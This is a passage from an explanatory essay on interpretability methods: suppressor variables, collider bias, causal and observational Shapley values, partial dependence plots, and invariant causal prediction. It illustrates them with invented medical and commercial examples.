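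Wilming, Budding and colleagues showed the same problem with more features. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels. The class label affected pixels in the upper left and lower left corners. A separate source of noise affected the upper left and upper right corners, so the upper right was useful only for removing noise from the upper left. They trained linear classifiers and measured how often each explanation method ranked a pixel related to the label above an unrelated one.

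When the signal was strong, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. Pattern and FIRM produced nearly perfect rankings, but LIME and permutation importance were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. SHAP did moderately well when its option for correlated features was switched on. Some methods, including permutation importance, gave the upper right corner more importance than the lower left, where the label affected the pixels but this source of noise did not.

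The experiment counts an explanation as correct if it finds pixels associated with the label, which favours methods that measure this association. The results are good evidence that the other methods can't be trusted to find such pixels. They don't show that those methods describe the classifiers wrongly, because the classifiers did use the upper right corner.

### Breakfast and diabetes

Martin and Haufe use an example in which the best predictor seems to make an absurd claim. A doctor tests a patient's blood glucose, G, to find out whether he has diabetes (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0). The patient has ignored the instruction not to eat breakfast, and C is the amount of carbohydrate he ate. In this invented population,

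G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U,

where U is normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Carbohydrate intake has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25. It is independent of diabetes, which 15% of patients have.

Suppose the glucose reading is 130. For any given breakfast, we can compare this reading with the one we would expect with and without diabetes, and then combine the comparison with the 15% base rate:

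| Carbohydrate intake | Expected glucose without diabetes | Expected glucose with diabetes | Probability of diabetes at G = 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 93 | 133 | 0.99 |
| 60 | 109 | 149 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 125 | 165 | 0.0004 |

Without diabetes, a blood sugar reading of 130 is almost impossible after a small breakfast but normal after a very large one. So among patients with this reading, those who ate more are much less likely to have diabetes, even though breakfast size doesn't affect diabetes and isn't associated with it in this population as a whole.

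The graph is C → G ← Y, so glucose is a collider. Conditioning on it makes its two causes dependent, just as two independent diseases become associated among hospital patients. Here the model conditions on glucose by using it as an input, not because anyone selected patients by their glucose, so the dependence arises even with data from the whole population.

The observational Shapley value of breakfast averages its contribution before and after glucose is known. It contributes nothing until glucose is known, and then it changes the probability of diabetes from 0.18, the average for all patients with a reading of 130, to the value in the table. The Shapley value is half this change, which is about 0.41 for an intake of 20, 0.02 for 60 and −0.09 for 100. A plot of these values for many patients would show them falling as breakfast gets larger, and someone who didn't know how the body works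 could take this as evidence that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

Martin and Haufe treat suppression and this kind of collider bias as the same thing. In the two-feature problem, X₁ is the collider because both the outcome and the noise affect it. Martin and Haufe's definition of a suppressor is wider than the one used here, since it also includes features that are associated with the outcome and connected to it through a collider.

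### Shapley values with causal context

To remove the bias, Martin and Haufe propose cc-Shapley values, short for causal context Shapley. When they calculate the importance of a feature Xⱼ, they call the other features in the set S its context. Ordinary observational Shapley values condition on the context. cc-Shapley values set it by intervention:

I(j, S) = E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)].

The cc-Shapley value of Xⱼ is the average of these terms over all contexts, with the usual Shapley weights. Here do(S) is an intervention on the variables in the world, or at least in a causal model of it, whereas interventional Shapley values use interventions on a program's inputs.

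In the breakfast example, setting glucose from outside removes the arrows into it, so glucose no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes. It then can't connect them, and breakfast gets a value of zero. When the method calculates the importance of glucose, breakfast is the context. Nothing in the model causes breakfast, so setting it to 20 gives the same probabilities as observing that it is 20. Glucose therefore keeps the benefit of correcting for breakfast.

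A drawback, which Martin and Haufe accept, is that cc-Shapley values don't generally add up to the prediction minus the baseline, because the method treats a feature differently when it is part of the context. For the patient with a reading of 130 and an intake of 20, the predicted probability of diabetes is 0.84 above the base rate. Ordinary Shapley values divide all of this between the two features, with 0.44 for glucose and 0.41 for breakfast (they don't sum to exactly 0.84 because of rounding). The cc-Shapley values are 0.44 and 0, which leave almost half of the difference unassigned.

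A non-zero cc-Shapley value also doesn't mean that changing the feature would change the outcome. The method intervenes on the context but only observes the feature. Glucose gets a high value because it is an effect of diabetes, but in this model lowering it would not cure the patient. Martin and Haufe chose this design because some other causal versions of the Shapley value give glucose no importance.

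Martin and Haufe also tested the idea on 3,000 random linear causal models, each with eight features and an outcome. They drew 30,000 cases from each model and estimated the coefficient of one feature, X₁, in three ways: alone, with a second feature X₂ as an ordinary control, and with X₂ set by intervention. In the models that interested them most, where X₂ acted almost entirely as a collider between X₁ and the outcome, controlling for X₂ usually moved the coefficient far from its value for X₁ alone, while intervening on X₂ left it unchanged. They recovered the graphs from the data with a version of LiNGAM, which requires linear equations and non-normal noise, but they had generated the data to meet those requirements.

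In another simulation, the outcome is type 2 diabetes and the features are body mass index, blood glucose and average blood sugar. Under the simulation's equations, a higher body mass index raises the probability of diabetes, from 12% at an index of 25 to 27% at 35. Yet the observational Shapley values suggest that a high index makes diabetes less likely. Both blood measurements depend on body mass index and on diabetes, so when a measurement is high, a high index partly explains it and makes diabetes a less likely explanation. The cc-Shapley value of body mass index is positive because it equals the index's association with diabetes when no other feature is known.

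I find this example more worrying than the breakfast one because checking for the statistical association property would not reveal the mistake. Body mass index is associated with diabetes, so a method that gives it importance doesn't violate the property, even if the sign is wrong.

The evidence from real data is weaker. Martin and Haufe used a well-known dataset on proteins in cells, with each concentration reduced to three levels, and tried to explain the level of the protein PKA. The observational Shapley values for two other proteins, PKC and P38, were partly negative, although each protein was positively associated with PKA on its own. The cc-Shapley values were closer to these simple associations. Collider bias in the observational values would produce this pattern, but the study had no independent measure of how important each protein should be. Martin and Haufe also assumed that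 a published causal graph was correct, fitted a model to it and explained data simulated from that model, so an error in the graph would affect the results.

### Why the data can't identify a suppressor

The main limitation of cc-Shapley values is that they require a known graph, and an example with normal variables shows why this can't be avoided. Let Y and X₂ be independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and let X₁ := Y + X₂ + noise, where the noise also has variance 1. X₂ is a suppressor. The best predictor of Y is ½X₁ − ½X₂, but changing X₂ has no effect on Y.

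The following program generates exactly the same distribution:

- X₁ is normal with mean 0 and variance 3.
- X₂ := X₁/3 + noise with variance 2/3.
- Y := ½X₁ − ½X₂ + noise with variance 1/2.

In this program, raising X₂ by one unit lowers Y by half a unit. X₁ could be the severity of an illness, X₂ the dose of a drug and Y the patient's symptoms a week later. Doctors give higher doses to sicker patients, and the greater severity exactly offsets the drug's benefit, so dose and symptoms are uncorrelated. It is now correct to interpret the negative weight on X₂ causally.

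The cc-Shapley value of X₂ is zero under the first program and usually not zero under the second. An analyst can't determine from the data which value to report. She can learn that X₂ is unrelated to Y on its own and that it helps prediction when X₁ is known, but both facts hold whether X₂ only removes noise or is a treatment whose effect a confounder hides.

Assuming faithfulness would exclude the second program, because its two influences cancel exactly. But if they nearly cancelled, the program would be faithful and the drug would have only a tiny association with symptoms. An analyst who treated every feature with a tiny association as a suppressor would then dismiss a drug that works. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge the opposite difficulty. A real suppressor may contain a small part of the signal, and they say it is unclear how much importance such a feature should have.

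Martin and Haufe mention further practical limits of their method. It assumes no hidden common causes. With many features it needs a lot of computation, because it fits two models for each combination of a feature and a context. It also needs features with a fixed meaning, so it doesn't work directly on image pixels.

### One feature at a time

If conditioning on other features creates the false association, a simpler remedy is to relate each feature to the outcome separately, without using the causal graph. The importance of breakfast is then E[Y | C] − E[Y], which is zero.

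For a linear model, Pattern does something close to this. It multiplies the model's weights by the covariance matrix of the features, which gives the covariance between each feature and the model's output. In the two-feature problem, this covariance is zero for X₂.

*Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to generalised additive models, which add up one curve per feature, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of features. The curves are fitted together, so a suppressor's curve doesn't have to be flat, although many people regard these models as easy to interpret because each curve can be plotted and read separately. The paper's method, PatternGAM, refits each curve to the outcome without the other features. Refitting can rescale a curve, flatten it or turn it upside down.

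In slides on this work, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2026) describe three kinds of feature in a model of deaths among hospital patients. The first had no information about mortality, but the model used it. The second was somewhat informative, but the model used it in the opposite direction. The third predicted mortality on its own, but the model didn't use it alongside the others. The researchers call the third an "indirect cause", which fits the pattern because an indirect cause adds no information once the direct causes are known. The pattern would also fit a feature that only shares a cause with mortality, so the label needs support from outside the data.

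The remedy fails when features matter only in combination, as in the problem with two coin flips that Fryer and colleagues used. An equivalent version has two independent features, X₁ and X₂, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the outcome Y := X₁X₂. Neither feature gets any importance when taken alone.

Martin and Haufe also make this point, but they give the example with variables that are 0 or 1, for which it is false. The product is then 1 only if both variables are 1, which happens a quarter of the time. Learning that X₁ is 1 raises that probability to a half, so X₁ alone provides information about the product.

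Clark and colleagues also have a version for pairs of features, which could handle a product of two variables. But a product of three such variables is unrelated to any one or two of them, so any fixed limit on the number of features considered together leaves some combinations undetected.

The corrected example is a problem for the statistical association property itself. Neither feature is associated with Y, so the property, read literally, rules out giving importance to either. Yet both cc-Shapley values and ordinary Shapley values give each feature half the credit, which seems right. Martin and Haufe prove that their method has the property only for features that the causal graph separates from the outcome. A feature with no association to the outcome is guaranteed to be separated from it only if the graph is faithful, and here it is not.

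Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, combine a suppressor with an interaction of this kind. They start with two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and a source of noise, d. The outcome is 1 if the signals have the same sign and −1 otherwise. The observed features are

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d.

The best classifier uses x₃ to remove the noise from the other two. It calculates (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) and returns the sign.

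The PatternLocal method explains one case at a time. It starts with a linear approximation of the model near that case, produced by LIME or a similar method. It then uses real data from the neighbourhood to measure how strongly each feature varies with the approximation's output. In a simulation with 2,500 cases, LIME, the gradient and a SHAP method all gave x₃ substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none. PatternLocal also gave importance to x₁ and x₂, unlike a fit of one feature to the outcome over the whole dataset.

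Gjølbye and colleagues support this by calculating that the importance of x₃ is exactly zero. But the calculation uses the features' covariances in the whole population, where d makes x₃ correlate with x₁ and x₂. In a very small neighbourhood, the density of the data hardly changes, so the features are almost uncorrelated. PatternLocal would then return nearly the same weights as the approximation it was meant to correct. So the neighbourhood has to be small enough for a straight line to fit the model but large enough to contain the correlations that reveal the suppressor.

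This example also doesn't fit the literal property. Each of the three features is independent of the outcome on its own, so the property can't distinguish x₁ and x₂, which should count, from x₃, which should not. We know from the equations that x₁ and x₂ contain the signals that determine the outcome, which is why they should count.

### Whether a suppressor is important

One can also reject the premise that a suppressor should get no importance. The best predictor in the breakfast example is a property of the distribution, and it depends on breakfast. At a glucose reading of 130, learning what the patient ate can move the probability of diabetes from 0.18 to 0.99 or almost zero. A doctor with that reading should ask about breakfast, and an explanation that gives breakfast no importance would leave out the reason for asking.

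On this view, methods such as SHAP are not wrong about suppressors, because they describe how the features jointly predict the outcome, and a feature can improve a joint prediction without being associated with the outcome on its own. Wilming, Budding and colleagues recognise influence on the model's decision as a separate meaning of importance. Gjølbye and colleagues rely on this meaning when they relate features to the model's output instead of the true outcome, because using the true outcome "would explain the task, not the model".

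Haufe and colleagues reply that people want explanations for purposes that require an association with the outcome, such as checking a model against expert knowledge, discovering risk factors and finding something to change. I think they are right about discovery and intervention. Someone looking for risk factors would waste time on breakfast, and someone looking for a treatment might do harm. But they overstate the case when they call the association necessary for all the purposes they discuss. One of those purposes is finding out which features a model uses, which they say a developer may want to know in order to drop the others.

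| Purpose | Should a suppressor count as important? |
|---|---|
| Choosing which inputs a model can do without | Yes, because removing it lowers accuracy |
| Deciding what else to ask or measure | Yes, because the answer can change the prediction |
| Looking for features associated with the outcome | No |
| Looking for something to change in order to change the outcome | No, and an associated feature may not work either |
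| Checking a model against expert knowledge | Only if the explanation says that the feature removes noise |

Neither kind of importance is enough for an audit of a hiring model. Haufe and colleagues point out that a model may give weight to a protected attribute, such as sex, either to use its association with job performance or to remove its influence on another feature. In the two-feature problem, X₂ could be a protected attribute and X₁ a test score that it distorts. The best predictor gives X₂ a weight of −1.01, and its output is independent of X₂. If an auditor took that weight as a sign of discrimination and deleted the attribute, the model would rely on the test score alone, and its output would have a correlation of 0.53 with the attribute.

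## When a statistical explanation can be read causally

An explanation of a distribution can't identify causes by itself, but someone who already knows enough about how the features and the outcome affect one another can read it causally. Partial dependence plots are the simplest case. In *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, Zhao and Hastie (2019) point out that the formula for these plots matches one that Judea Pearl published in 1993 for calculating the effect of an intervention from observational data.

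### Partial dependence and back-door adjustment

Let X_S be the feature of interest and X_C all the other features of a model f. The partial dependence plot shows

E[f(x_S, X_C)],

where the average runs over X_C in the whole population. Pearl's formula, known as back-door adjustment, is

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[ E[Y | X_S = x_S, X_C] ],

where the outer average also runs over X_C in the whole population. If f is the best predictor, f(x_S, X_C) equals the inner average. The plot then shows what would happen to the average outcome if someone set X_S to each value in turn.

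Pearl's formula holds if X_C meets the back-door criterion:

- X_C contains no effects of X_S, whether direct or indirect.
- X_C blocks every back-door path, which is any path between X_S and Y that starts with an arrow into X_S.

A path is a series of connected arrows, whichever way they point. Conditioning on a variable in the middle of a path blocks it, unless that variable is a collider on the path. A collider blocks the path by itself, and conditioning on it or on one of its effects can open the path. Roughly, each open back-door path is a source of confounding, so conditioning on X_C has to block all of them.

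A partial dependence plot averages over all the model's other inputs, so whoever chose those inputs also chose the adjustment variables, probably with only prediction in mind.

*Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models”* (Zhao, 2024) lists two further conditions. Consistency means that a value has the same effect when someone sets it as when it arises by itself. Overlap means that each value of X_S occurs with every combination of the other features. If doctors treated every severe case, there would be no data on untreated severe cases, and the model would have to extrapolate.

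An analyst can check the model's accuracy and the overlap with data. The data can't tell her whether she has recorded every confounder.

A single test score does not show where a model is inaccurate. In *PDP and Causal Interpretation*, Dassen simulated data from several causal graphs, trained random forests with default settings, and compared their partial dependence plots with the true intervention curves. When the model included the only confounder, the plots were close to the true curves except at the extreme values of the feature, where data were sparse and the plots flattened out.

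Even a correct plot shows only an average effect. In another of Dassen's examples, the outcome is X₁² − 15X₁X₂ plus noise, and both features are uniform between −1 and 1. Increasing X₁ from 0 to 1 raises the outcome by 1 when averaged over X₂, but it lowers the outcome by 14 when X₂ is 1 and raises it by 16 when X₂ is −1.

### A treatment that looks harmful

An invented hospital shows how adjustment works. Half its patients arrive with a severe form of an illness and half with a mild form, and doctors mostly treat the severe cases:

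| Condition on arrival | Share treated | Risk of death if treated | Risk of death if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Mild | 20% | 10% | 20% |

The treatment lowers the risk of death by ten percentage points for both severe and mild cases. Yet 170 of the 500 treated patients die (160 severe and 10 mild), compared with 130 of the 500 untreated patients (50 severe and 80 mild). The treatment therefore looks harmful in the raw comparison, 34% against 26%.

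Suppose a model predicts death perfectly from treatment and severity, in the sense that it returns the four risks in the table. Its partial dependence plot for treatment gives severe and mild cases equal weight, because each group makes up half the population:

- treated: ½ × 40% + ½ × 10% = 25%
- untreated: ½ × 50% + ½ × 20% = 35%

If severity is the only confounder, these are the death rates we would see if the hospital treated everyone or no one.

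Now suppose the hospital never recorded severity. The best predictor of death from treatment alone returns 34% for treated patients and 26% for untreated ones, and its partial dependence plot shows the same two numbers. The plot gives the wrong sign for the treatment effect, even though no model could predict death better from treatment alone. Adding blood type or any other feature unrelated to severity and death would not correct it.

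The choice of plot also matters when severity is in the model. A conditional partial dependence plot gives 34% and 26% again, since most of the treated patients were severely ill. These figures describe the association correctly, but the ordinary plot gives the effect of the treatment because it does not depend on how the doctors chose whom to treat.

### Mediators and colliders among the inputs

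The same numbers can support the opposite conclusion. Suppose doctors assign the treatment by coin flip, and the column we called severity records complications a week later. Complications develop in 80% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients. The risks of death are the same as before, with "complications" replacing "severe" and "no complications" replacing "mild".

The joint distribution is the same as in the first version, so the best predictor and its partial dependence plot are the same too. The plot still shows 25% for treated patients and 35% for untreated ones. But if the hospital treated everyone, 80% would develop complications and 34% would die. If it treated no one, 26% would die, so treating everyone would now cause eight more deaths per hundred patients.

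Because the complications are a mediator, the plot leaves out any effect the treatment has through them. It shows only the direct effect, which is how the treatment would change the risk of death if it had no influence on complications. Zhao and Hastie distinguish this from the total effect, which a hospital needs to know to decide whether to offer the treatment.

In one of Dassen's simulations, a feature affected the outcome only through a mediator, and the model received both variables. Because the feature had no direct effect, its plot should in theory have been flat. The random forests' curves sloped instead, and in four of nine combinations of noise and sample size they sloped down, although the true total effect was positive. With an imperfect model, the plot may not show even the direct effect correctly.

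Including a collider can make a variable appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose that doctors assign another treatment by coin flip and that it doesn't work, so 20% of patients die with or without it. A board reviews the files of 60% of the patients who were treated, died, or both, and of 10% of the other patients. Whether the board reviewed a file is a collider, because treatment and death both affect it.

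A model that predicts death from treatment and review will be more accurate than one without the review. For treated patients, the best prediction is 20% in either case. For untreated patients it is 60% if the board reviewed the file and 10% if not. Since the board reviews 40% of all files, the partial dependence plot shows

- treated: 20%
- untreated: 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%.

The useless treatment appears to prevent a third of deaths.

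An analyst could avoid this by using only features recorded before the treatment, but that rule isn't always enough. Zhao and Hastie draw a graph in which one variable is both a confounder and a collider. In the hospital example, severity could be such a variable if it affects both treatment and death, while a patient's home district affects severity and treatment, and smoking affects severity and death. Adjusting for severity removes the confounding it causes but makes district and smoking dependent, which opens a new path between treatment and death. The analyst has to adjust for district or smoking as well.

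Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, ask how much someone must know merely to identify direct causes. They change one input, keep the others at their actual values, and average the change in the prediction. Only a direct cause can have a non-zero average if the data are faithful to the causal graph, the model is exactly right, there are no hidden variables, and no feature is an effect of the outcome. An analyst who accepts the first three assumptions needs to know only which features come before the outcome, not how they affect one another. A biologist, for instance, may know that genes affect a protein without knowing how the genes affect each other.

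Cheng and colleagues also state the converse, that every direct cause has a non-zero average, but this can fail if a cause helps some people as much as it harms others. Identifying a direct cause is also not enough to make a decision. In the version with complications, the treatment's direct effect is to lower the risk of death, but the hospital still shouldn't use it.

If some direct causes are hidden, features that are only proxies for them can also have non-zero averages. Cheng and colleagues accept these proxies as substitutes for the hidden causes. That may be reasonable for judging whether a model relies on sensible information, but not for choosing what to change. In the renewal simulation, the number of bugs reported was a proxy for how much a customer needed the product, and changing that number had no effect on renewal.

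### Distance and house prices in Boston

Zhao and Hastie apply these ideas to a well-known dataset on 506 areas around Boston, where the outcome is the median house price. One feature is the distance to five employment centres. In the raw data, houses farther from the centres cost more. Zhao and Hastie interpret this association as the total effect of distance, since the other features are unlikely to determine where an area is.

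They then trained a random forest on all the features and drew a curve for each of several areas, showing how the predicted price changes with distance while the other features stay the same. The average of these individual conditional expectation curves is the partial dependence plot. The curves slope the other way, so among otherwise similar areas, those nearer the centres have higher predicted prices, though the difference is substantial only very close to the city. Zhao and Hastie suggest that people will pay to live near the centres, but that central districts have other disadvantages, such as more crime.

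This explanation is plausible, and the contradiction between the two slopes is no reason to dismiss either. But both causal readings depend on assumptions the data can't confirm. For example, the harbour might have attracted employers and also affected house prices directly, which would confound the total effect. The direct-effect reading also requires that nothing unrecorded affects both prices and a mediator such as crime. Zhao and Hastie say that their causal assumptions are subjective judgements, and that such plots should suggest hypotheses rather than replace experiments or carefully designed observational studies.

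### Shapley values that use a causal graph

Several researchers have built the causal graph into the explanation method. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) shows why with an example about salaries. Age affects education, education affects seniority, and all three affect salary. Suppose we know only that an employee has a degree and need to fill in her age and seniority.

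The interventional Shapley value draws age and seniority from the whole workforce, which ignores that a degree may lead to a more senior job. The observational version draws both from people with degrees, as if getting a degree could change someone's age. To find the effect of the degree, we should leave the distribution of age unchanged and let seniority change with the degree.

**Causal Shapley values** do this. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define the value function as

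v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

The intervention sets the known features in the world, and the other features respond according to the causal graph. But the quantity explained is still f, the model's prediction.

In an example from Heskes and colleagues, a model predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature and ignores the season, which affects the temperature. On two days at 13 °C, one in autumn and one in winter, interventional Shapley values give the same explanation. Causal Shapley values give part of the credit to the season and reflect that 13 °C is warm for winter and cool for autumn. Their method can also divide each feature's score into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through other features.

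**Asymmetric Shapley values** (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) keep the observational value function, which conditions on the known features without intervening. The version used for causal explanations averages only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. A cause therefore gets credit for whatever it reveals about its effects, while the effects get credit only for what they add once their causes are known. These values also explain the model's prediction.

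The method needs only a partial order of the features. In census data on income, Frye and colleagues placed age, sex, native country and race before eight other features, such as education, occupation and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicts several of the later features.

However, asymmetric Shapley values can't distinguish a causal effect from confounding. Heskes and colleagues describe a model that predicts hours of sleep from sleep apnoea and ignores obesity. If a genetic predisposition causes both conditions and neither affects the other, changing whether someone is obese would not change the prediction. Obesity still gets a nonzero asymmetric Shapley value, while its causal Shapley value is zero.

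**do-Shapley values** are meant for the outcome itself. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, replace the prediction f(X) with the real outcome:

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)].

They prove that this is the only measure that satisfies four axioms, one of which is that a feature with no effect on the outcome gets a score of zero. (The names are not always reliable: *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) uses "causal Shapley value" as another name for the do-Shapley value.)

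In the diabetes example, the result depends on whether a method explains the model or the outcome. Martin and Haufe calculated causal Shapley values for a model that predicts diabetes from breakfast and blood glucose, and breakfast still seemed to protect against the disease because the model uses it that way. do-Shapley values would give zero to both features, since neither affects diabetes in that population. Those zeros are right for finding a treatment but don't help with diagnosis. cc-Shapley values neither make breakfast look protective nor give zero to both features.

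### Scores for one patient, and what a wrong graph does to them

Take a severely ill patient who received the treatment in the first version of the hospital example. Her risk of death is 40%, ten percentage points above the average of 30%, and each method divides these ten points between severity and treatment:

| Shapley value | Score for treatment | Score for severity |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | +1 | +9 |
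| Interventional | −5 | +15 |
| Asymmetric, severity first | −2 | +12 |
| Causal or do-Shapley, severity → treatment | −3.5 | +13.5 |
| Asymmetric, treatment first | +4 | +6 |
| Causal or do-Shapley, treatment → severity | −0.5 | +10.5 |

The causal and do-Shapley values agree here because the model is perfect and severity is the only confounder. Both are −3.5 for treatment, the average of its contributions in the two possible orders. Setting treatment first lowers the expected risk from 30% to 25%. If we set severity first, the expected risk is 42%, since doctors treat 80% of severe cases, and then setting treatment lowers it to 40%.

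Treating this patient lowers her risk from 50% to 40%, and none of the scores equals that effect. A Shapley value compares her treatment with what patients typically receive, but a doctor needs to compare treating her with not treating her. So even with the right graph, the scores do not replace a direct estimate of E[Y | do(X = x)] for each available option.

In the last two rows, the analyst has the arrow between severity and treatment wrong. The asymmetric score for treatment changes sign, and the causal score falls almost to zero. The scores still add up to ten, so nothing in the output indicates the error.

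Wrongly adding an arrow can change asymmetric Shapley values even if the arrow has no strength. Heskes and colleagues use a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is 1. When the model returns 1, each feature gets a score of ¼. If an analyst merely specifies that one feature precedes the other, the asymmetric values become 0 for the earlier feature and ½ for the later one, while the causal Shapley values stay at ¼ each.

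A hidden confounder causes different problems for different methods. If the hospital didn't record severity, the model returns 34% for treated patients, and the causal Shapley value of treatment is +4 even if the analyst draws the right graph. This value correctly explains the model, but the model can't be used to judge the treatment.

The right graph would show that the data don't determine the do-Shapley values. Jung and colleagues show that these values can be calculated from observational data if, among other things, no hidden common cause links a feature to something it directly affects. They illustrate their method with the subscription company from SHAP's documentation, but they treat product need as a recorded feature. If product need isn't recorded, it is a hidden common cause of discount and renewal, so the condition fails.

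Parafita and colleagues say that the software should stop with an error in such cases. It can do so only if the analyst has included the hidden cause in the graph, and otherwise it will return a number. Parafita and colleagues warn that their method is sensitive to errors in the graph.

With n features there are up to 2ⁿ interventions to estimate, and earlier approaches needed a separate formula for many of them. Parafita and colleagues instead train one generative model that follows the causal graph and use it to simulate every intervention. In a test with 100 variables, they explained a single case in about 21 minutes by sampling 1,000 orders. This makes the calculation feasible, but the user must still supply the graph. The software package *shapr* (2025), which computes asymmetric and causal Shapley values, likewise requires the user to provide a causal order. For causal values, the user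 must also state where there is confounding.

### Causal dependence plots

Plots can also use a causal graph. In *Causal Dependence Plots*, Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023) combine a predictive model with a causal model of its input features. To draw a total dependence plot, they set one feature to a series of values, use the causal model to work out how the other features respond, and record the predictions. Other versions show only the direct or only the indirect dependence. Loftus and colleagues prove that the direct version is identical to an ordinary partial dependence plot.

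In their example, parents' income P affects school funding F, and both affect graduates' salaries S:

F := 2P³ + noise

S := F − P² + noise.

Raising P from 0 to 1 lowers the average salary by 1 directly and raises it by 2 through school funding, so the total effect is +1. A partial dependence plot of a perfect model would show only the direct decrease of 1.

These plots explain the model's predictions, so where the model is wrong about salaries, the plots are too. Loftus and colleagues trained a random forest on data from these equations. With funding held fixed, its predictions rose with parents' income, although true salaries fall. The causal model of the features can't correct this error because it doesn't include salary.

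An error in the causal model changes the total and indirect plots but not the direct one. In the hospital example, such an error reverses the comparison. With the same predictive model, the total dependence plot for treatment shows 25% against 35% if severity comes first, and 34% against 26% if the column records complications. Loftus and colleagues suggest drawing the plot under several plausible graphs when the right one is uncertain. The hospital analyst would then see that the decision depends on what the column records, which she hasn't yet established.

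### Experiments and knowledge of the setting

A randomised trial would settle the question without needing a graph of the other variables. In the version with severity, the raw death rates in the trial would be 25% with treatment and 35% without. In the version with complications, they would be 34% with treatment and 26% without.

When a trial isn't possible, knowing how the data arose can help an analyst decide whether to read an explanation causally. In the hospital example, if staff filled in the disputed column before treatment, it can't record complications of the treatment. But a hidden confounder, such as frailty, could still have led doctors to withhold treatment from some patients and also made those patients more likely to die. To judge whether this is likely, the analyst would have to ask the doctors how they decide whom to treat.

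Like the first two kinds of knowledge, a third kind comes from outside the original dataset, but it doesn't require a controlled experiment or a complete graph.

### Invariant causal prediction

Associations often differ between hospitals, countries or years. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses these differences to find causes. The distribution of an outcome given all its direct causes should be the same in every setting, provided the settings don't differ in how the outcome itself arises. If we leave out some of the causes, the distribution may differ between settings.

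The method, called invariant causal prediction, has three steps:

1. For every possible set of features, test whether the outcome depends on those features in the same way in all settings.
2. Keep the sets that pass.
3. Report only the features that belong to every set that passed.

The set of direct causes should pass the test. If it does, any feature that belongs to every passing set must be a direct cause. The method reports only these features, so if the test wrongly rejects the set of direct causes at most 5% of the time, the method will wrongly report a feature as a direct cause at most 5% of the time.

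Suppose 30% of patients at a second hospital are severe cases, compared with 50% at the first, and the second hospital treats half of its patients regardless of severity. Patients with the same severity and treatment have the same risk at both hospitals.

| Features in the set | Death rates in the first hospital | Death rates in the second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 24% |
| Treatment | treated 34%, untreated 26% | treated 19%, untreated 29% |
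| Severity | severe 42%, mild 18% | severe 45%, mild 15% |
| Both | the four original risks | the same four risks |

With enough patients, only the set with both features passes, so the method correctly identifies both as direct causes of death. If the two hospitals had been identical, every set would have passed, including the empty one, and the method would have identified no causes. Peters and colleagues consider this an advantage, since the method doesn't name a cause when the data can't identify one.

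The analyst doesn't need to know what differs between the settings. Peters and colleagues illustrate this with gene-knockout experiments, which disabled one gene at a time. The activity of one gene varied more in the experiments than in ordinary observations, so the empty set failed. After accounting for a second gene's activity, they could no longer detect a difference. The second gene is therefore a plausible cause, but a difference may have gone undetected, and other sets of genes might also pass.

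Even when the method correctly finds the direct causes of death, it doesn't determine whether one of them affects the other. If the disputed column recorded complications, the two hospitals would produce the same table and the method would again report both features, so the hospital still wouldn't know the total effect of its treatment.

The method also assumes that the setting does not directly affect the outcome. If the second hospital had better nurses, patients with the same severity and treatment would have a lower risk there, and the set of true causes would fail the test. Peters and colleagues mainly consider linear models without hidden confounders, and a hidden confounder can make the method report a false cause.

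For example, suppose that only careful people install the budgeting app, and that care alone makes them more likely to pay on time. In one shop half the customers are careful, and in another 80% are. In both shops, 80% of app users and 20% of other customers pay on time, but the overall rate is 50% in the first shop and 68% in the second. The empty set therefore fails the test and the app passes, so the method reports the app as a cause of payment. Data from a third shop that installed the app on every customer's phone would expose the mistake, because fewer than 80% of app users there would pay on time.

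## Whether explanations help people detect spurious correlations

Most people who look at a feature attribution have neither a causal graph nor data from several hospitals or shops. They check whether the features with the highest scores make sense. If a model for detecting arthritis relies on the hospital's initials in the corner of an X-ray, they suspect a spurious correlation. Such checks have exposed some seriously flawed models. But when researchers planted a flaw in a model, participants who didn't know what to look for failed to reject it.

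### Reliance, association and spuriousness

Someone who dismisses a feature as a spurious correlation is making three judgements, and each needs different evidence:

| Judgement | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| The model relies on the feature | changing the feature in the input and watching the prediction |
| The feature is associated with the outcome in the data | measuring the association, with or without a model |
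| The association is spurious | knowing where the association comes from |

A model can ignore a feature that is strongly associated with the outcome, or rely on one that is not, such as a suppressor. If it relies on an associated feature, the association may be a good reason for the prediction.

An explanation can help people see which features a model relies on and which are associated with the label. It can't show that an association is spurious, because a shortcut (a spurious feature that a model exploits) is a real regularity in the training distribution. Suppose a specialist clinic supplies 400 of 1,000 knee X-rays and stamps its initials on each one. Arthritis affects 90% of its patients and 20% of the others. A rule that looks only at the stamp is right 84% of the time, and it will do just as well on new X-rays from the same sources. An accurate explanation of these data gives high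 scores to both the stamp and a narrowed joint, so people need to know that the stamp is not a symptom of arthritis to treat the two differently.

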